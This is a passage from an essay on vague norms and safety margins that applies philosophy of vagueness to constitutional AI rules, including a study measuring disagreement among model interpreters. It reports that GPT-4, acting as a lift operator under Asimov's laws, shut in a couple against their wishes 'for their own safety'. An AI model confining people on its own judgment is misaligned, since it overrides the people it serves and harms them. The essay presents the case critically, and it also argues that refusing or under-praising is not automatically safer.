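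Silk takes this example from the philosopher Scott Soames, who uses it against epistemicism. Soames argues that if "vehicle" already has an exact meaning, a judge must try to apply that meaning whatever the lawmakers wanted, and cannot rule differently in the two situations. Silk answers that the lawmakers' purpose may be one of the facts about the word's use that fix its meaning. On either account, a visitor who wants to stay on the safe side has to find out what the ban is for.

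Other norms have several scales at once. "Drive with reasonable care" covers speed, distance, attention and the state of the tyres. If one driver is slower but another leaves a longer gap to the car ahead, neither is clearly the more careful. But people may not need to rank every case. They can take a case that everyone accepts and be at least as careful in every respect. A driver who leaves a longer gap than a clearly careful driver did, and matches that driver in every other respect on the same road in the same weather, is normally safe too.

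This method soon stops working, because no two situations match in every respect. The same change can also make one situation safer and another more dangerous. Driving more slowly is usually safer, but a very slow car on a fast motorway is a hazard. Lawyers who reason from precedent face the same difficulty, and much of their work is arguing about which differences matter.

"Do not flatter" has no single scale on which to set a margin. Suppose a student shows a poem to a teacher, or to a language model. The possible answers can't be ranked simply by how much praise they contain, because strong praise for an excellent poem is accurate, while mild praise for a terrible one can be flattery. It also matters which features the answer praises, and whether the student needs encouragement or is about to spend a year's savings on printing the poems. A compliment may be sincere from one person and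 flattery from another who wants a favour. Someone who resolves to be "safer" therefore doesn't know which way to adjust the answer, and estimating any single quantity more accurately would not help much.

### How wide is the range?

At the bridge, a driver can reduce the error by measuring again. If the errors are independent, the average of nine readings has a third of the error of a single reading. Asking nine people what "reasonable" means gives a more accurate picture of how much opinions differ, but it doesn't make them differ less. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski of judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. For many sentences, people still disagreed when the researchers collected more answers or supplied more context.

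A margin therefore has to cover the whole spread, and one can try to measure it. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, do this for the written principles that some developers use to train language models. In this training method, called constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of principles, and developers use its judgements to train a model. The researchers replace the single judge with a panel of "reasonable interpreters" and measure disagreement about a case as

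D = −Σ P(y)·log P(y),

where P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. If five interpreters must each answer yes or no, D is 0 when they all agree, 0.72 when one dissents and 0.97 when they split three to two, with logarithms to base 2. A case with D = 0 is the panel's version of a clear case.

Researchers adapted 56 rules from the published principles behind Anthropic's Claude models and had five language models apply them to real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%. A developer who wanted to satisfy every reading of that rule would have few conversations to learn from.

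He and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the disagreement. A developer can tell the interpreters how to read the rules, for example narrowly by the text or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the panel was least consistent, or nearly so, without such instructions. A developer can also rewrite the rules to minimize disagreement in the most contested case, much as an agency issues detailed regulations under a vague statute. In both tests, the interpreters agreed significantly more often afterwards.

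Both methods narrow the range of sharpenings, so a smaller margin is enough. British lawmakers narrowed the range for heavy goods vehicles when they chose a threshold of 3,500 kg.

But interpreters can agree on a bad rule. All of them would apply "refuse every request" the same way, and nobody would accept it as a reading of "do not help anyone do harm". He and colleagues allow for a penalty on undesirable rewordings, such as those that differ a lot from the original text, but a small edit can still change a clear case, as when "2 days" becomes "12 days". Since an admissible sharpening must leave the clear cases as they are, a developer would do better to keep a list of them and reject any rewording that changes one. The two formal versions of the German distance rule protect the clear cases in much the same way.

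It takes many interpreters to establish that a case is clear. If five out of five accept an act, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 45% of similar interpreters would reject it. Lowering that figure to 5% takes 59 interpreters who all agree. The calculation assumes that they judge independently, but the five models came from three companies and probably learned from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* also reports a study in which different models applying the same set of principles agreed only 73% of the time, while two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

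Even a perfect survey leaves some doubt about where the range ends. Mahtani points out that "definitely" is itself vague. A claim is definitely true if it holds under every interpretation sufficiently similar to the right one, and people can disagree about how similar is sufficient. The caller who allows 15 minutes for the vagueness of "late" may wonder whether 10 or 20 would be better, and then how sure to be of the answer.

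If each further allowance were a third of the one before, the total would approach 22.5 minutes, so the margin could stay finite even if the doubts never ended. The doubts may also end. Williamson argued that if a sentence's vagueness doesn't end at one of the first two levels, it never ends. His proof assumes that if one interpretation is close enough to another to count, the reverse is also true. Mahtani compares this with two people who live 5 miles apart. If one calls anything within 10 miles "near" and the other only anything within 1 mile, the first agrees that they live near each other and the second doesn't. Interpretations can differ in the same way about what counts as close, and then the proof fails. In practice most people stop after one allowance, and the Talmud's rule against a fence around a fence requires this.

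### Harm on both sides

A truck driver who turns back loses time but wrongs nobody. If the truck is carrying blood to a hospital, the detour may break a duty to a patient. When keeping a margin breaches another norm in this way, the fourth premise fails. The Texas doctors who waited for infections were in this position.

He and colleagues give an example in which they asked GPT-4 to act as a lift operator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Earlier passengers told it that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple who seemed not to know this then got in and insisted on going to the lobby. The model shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety, avoiding one kind of harm by imprisoning two people. After the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let the couple out on the grounds that holding them longer risked more harm than good.

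Ranking norms, as American law does by putting federal law above conflicting state law, could settle which way to err, but it doesn't do so for Asimov's laws. They are already ranked, and the first forbids a robot both to injure people and to let them come to harm through inaction. Under that law, neither opening the doors nor keeping them shut is the safe side. The principles for language models have a milder form of the same problem. He and colleagues note that an instruction to be as helpful as possible often conflicts with the rules on safety.

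Sometimes a single act can satisfy both norms. The lift operator could have told the couple about the lockdown and then taken them to the lobby if they still wanted to go. Giving partial help instead of refusing works similarly. But someone has to think of such an act, and keeping a wider margin from one of the norms doesn't help them find it.

Avoiding flattery inherently risks harm in the other direction, because it means praising less, and too little praise is unfair. To see what a margin would do, we can pretend that the teacher can score the poem and the praise on one scale from 0 to 10. Suppose everyone accepts praise within 1 point of what the poem deserves, nobody accepts praise 2 or more points off in either direction, and opinions differ in between. The teacher's judgement of poems may be wrong by up to 0.8 points.

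A teacher who gives the praise that seems right is never more than 0.8 points off, and so satisfies every sharpening of both norms. A teacher who is afraid of flattering and takes off half a point may end up 1.3 points too low, which some people would call unfair. The largest safe margin is 0.2 points. If the teacher's judgement can be wrong by 1.5 points, no margin is safe. With no margin, the praise may be 1.5 points too high or too low. Taking off half a point limits the excess to 1 point, but the praise may then be 2 points too low, which everyone would call unfair.

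The teacher is in the same position as the robot in a corridor too narrow for its margins. However, nobody can really score flattery to a tenth of a point the way one can measure a corridor in centimetres. The calculation still shows that the teacher should aim for the middle and learn to judge poems better, because guarding against one fault soon leads to the opposite one.

A developer who wants a language model to avoid flattery can apply this by giving examples from both sides, as López-Ávila and colleagues did for requests about elections. The developer could write a gushing, a fair and a dismissive review of each of many poems, good and bad, and train the model to prefer the fair one. Including clear cases on both sides would keep the model from learning that less praise is always safer. The examples would cover flattery that shows in the text, but not flattery that depends on what the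 speaker wants.
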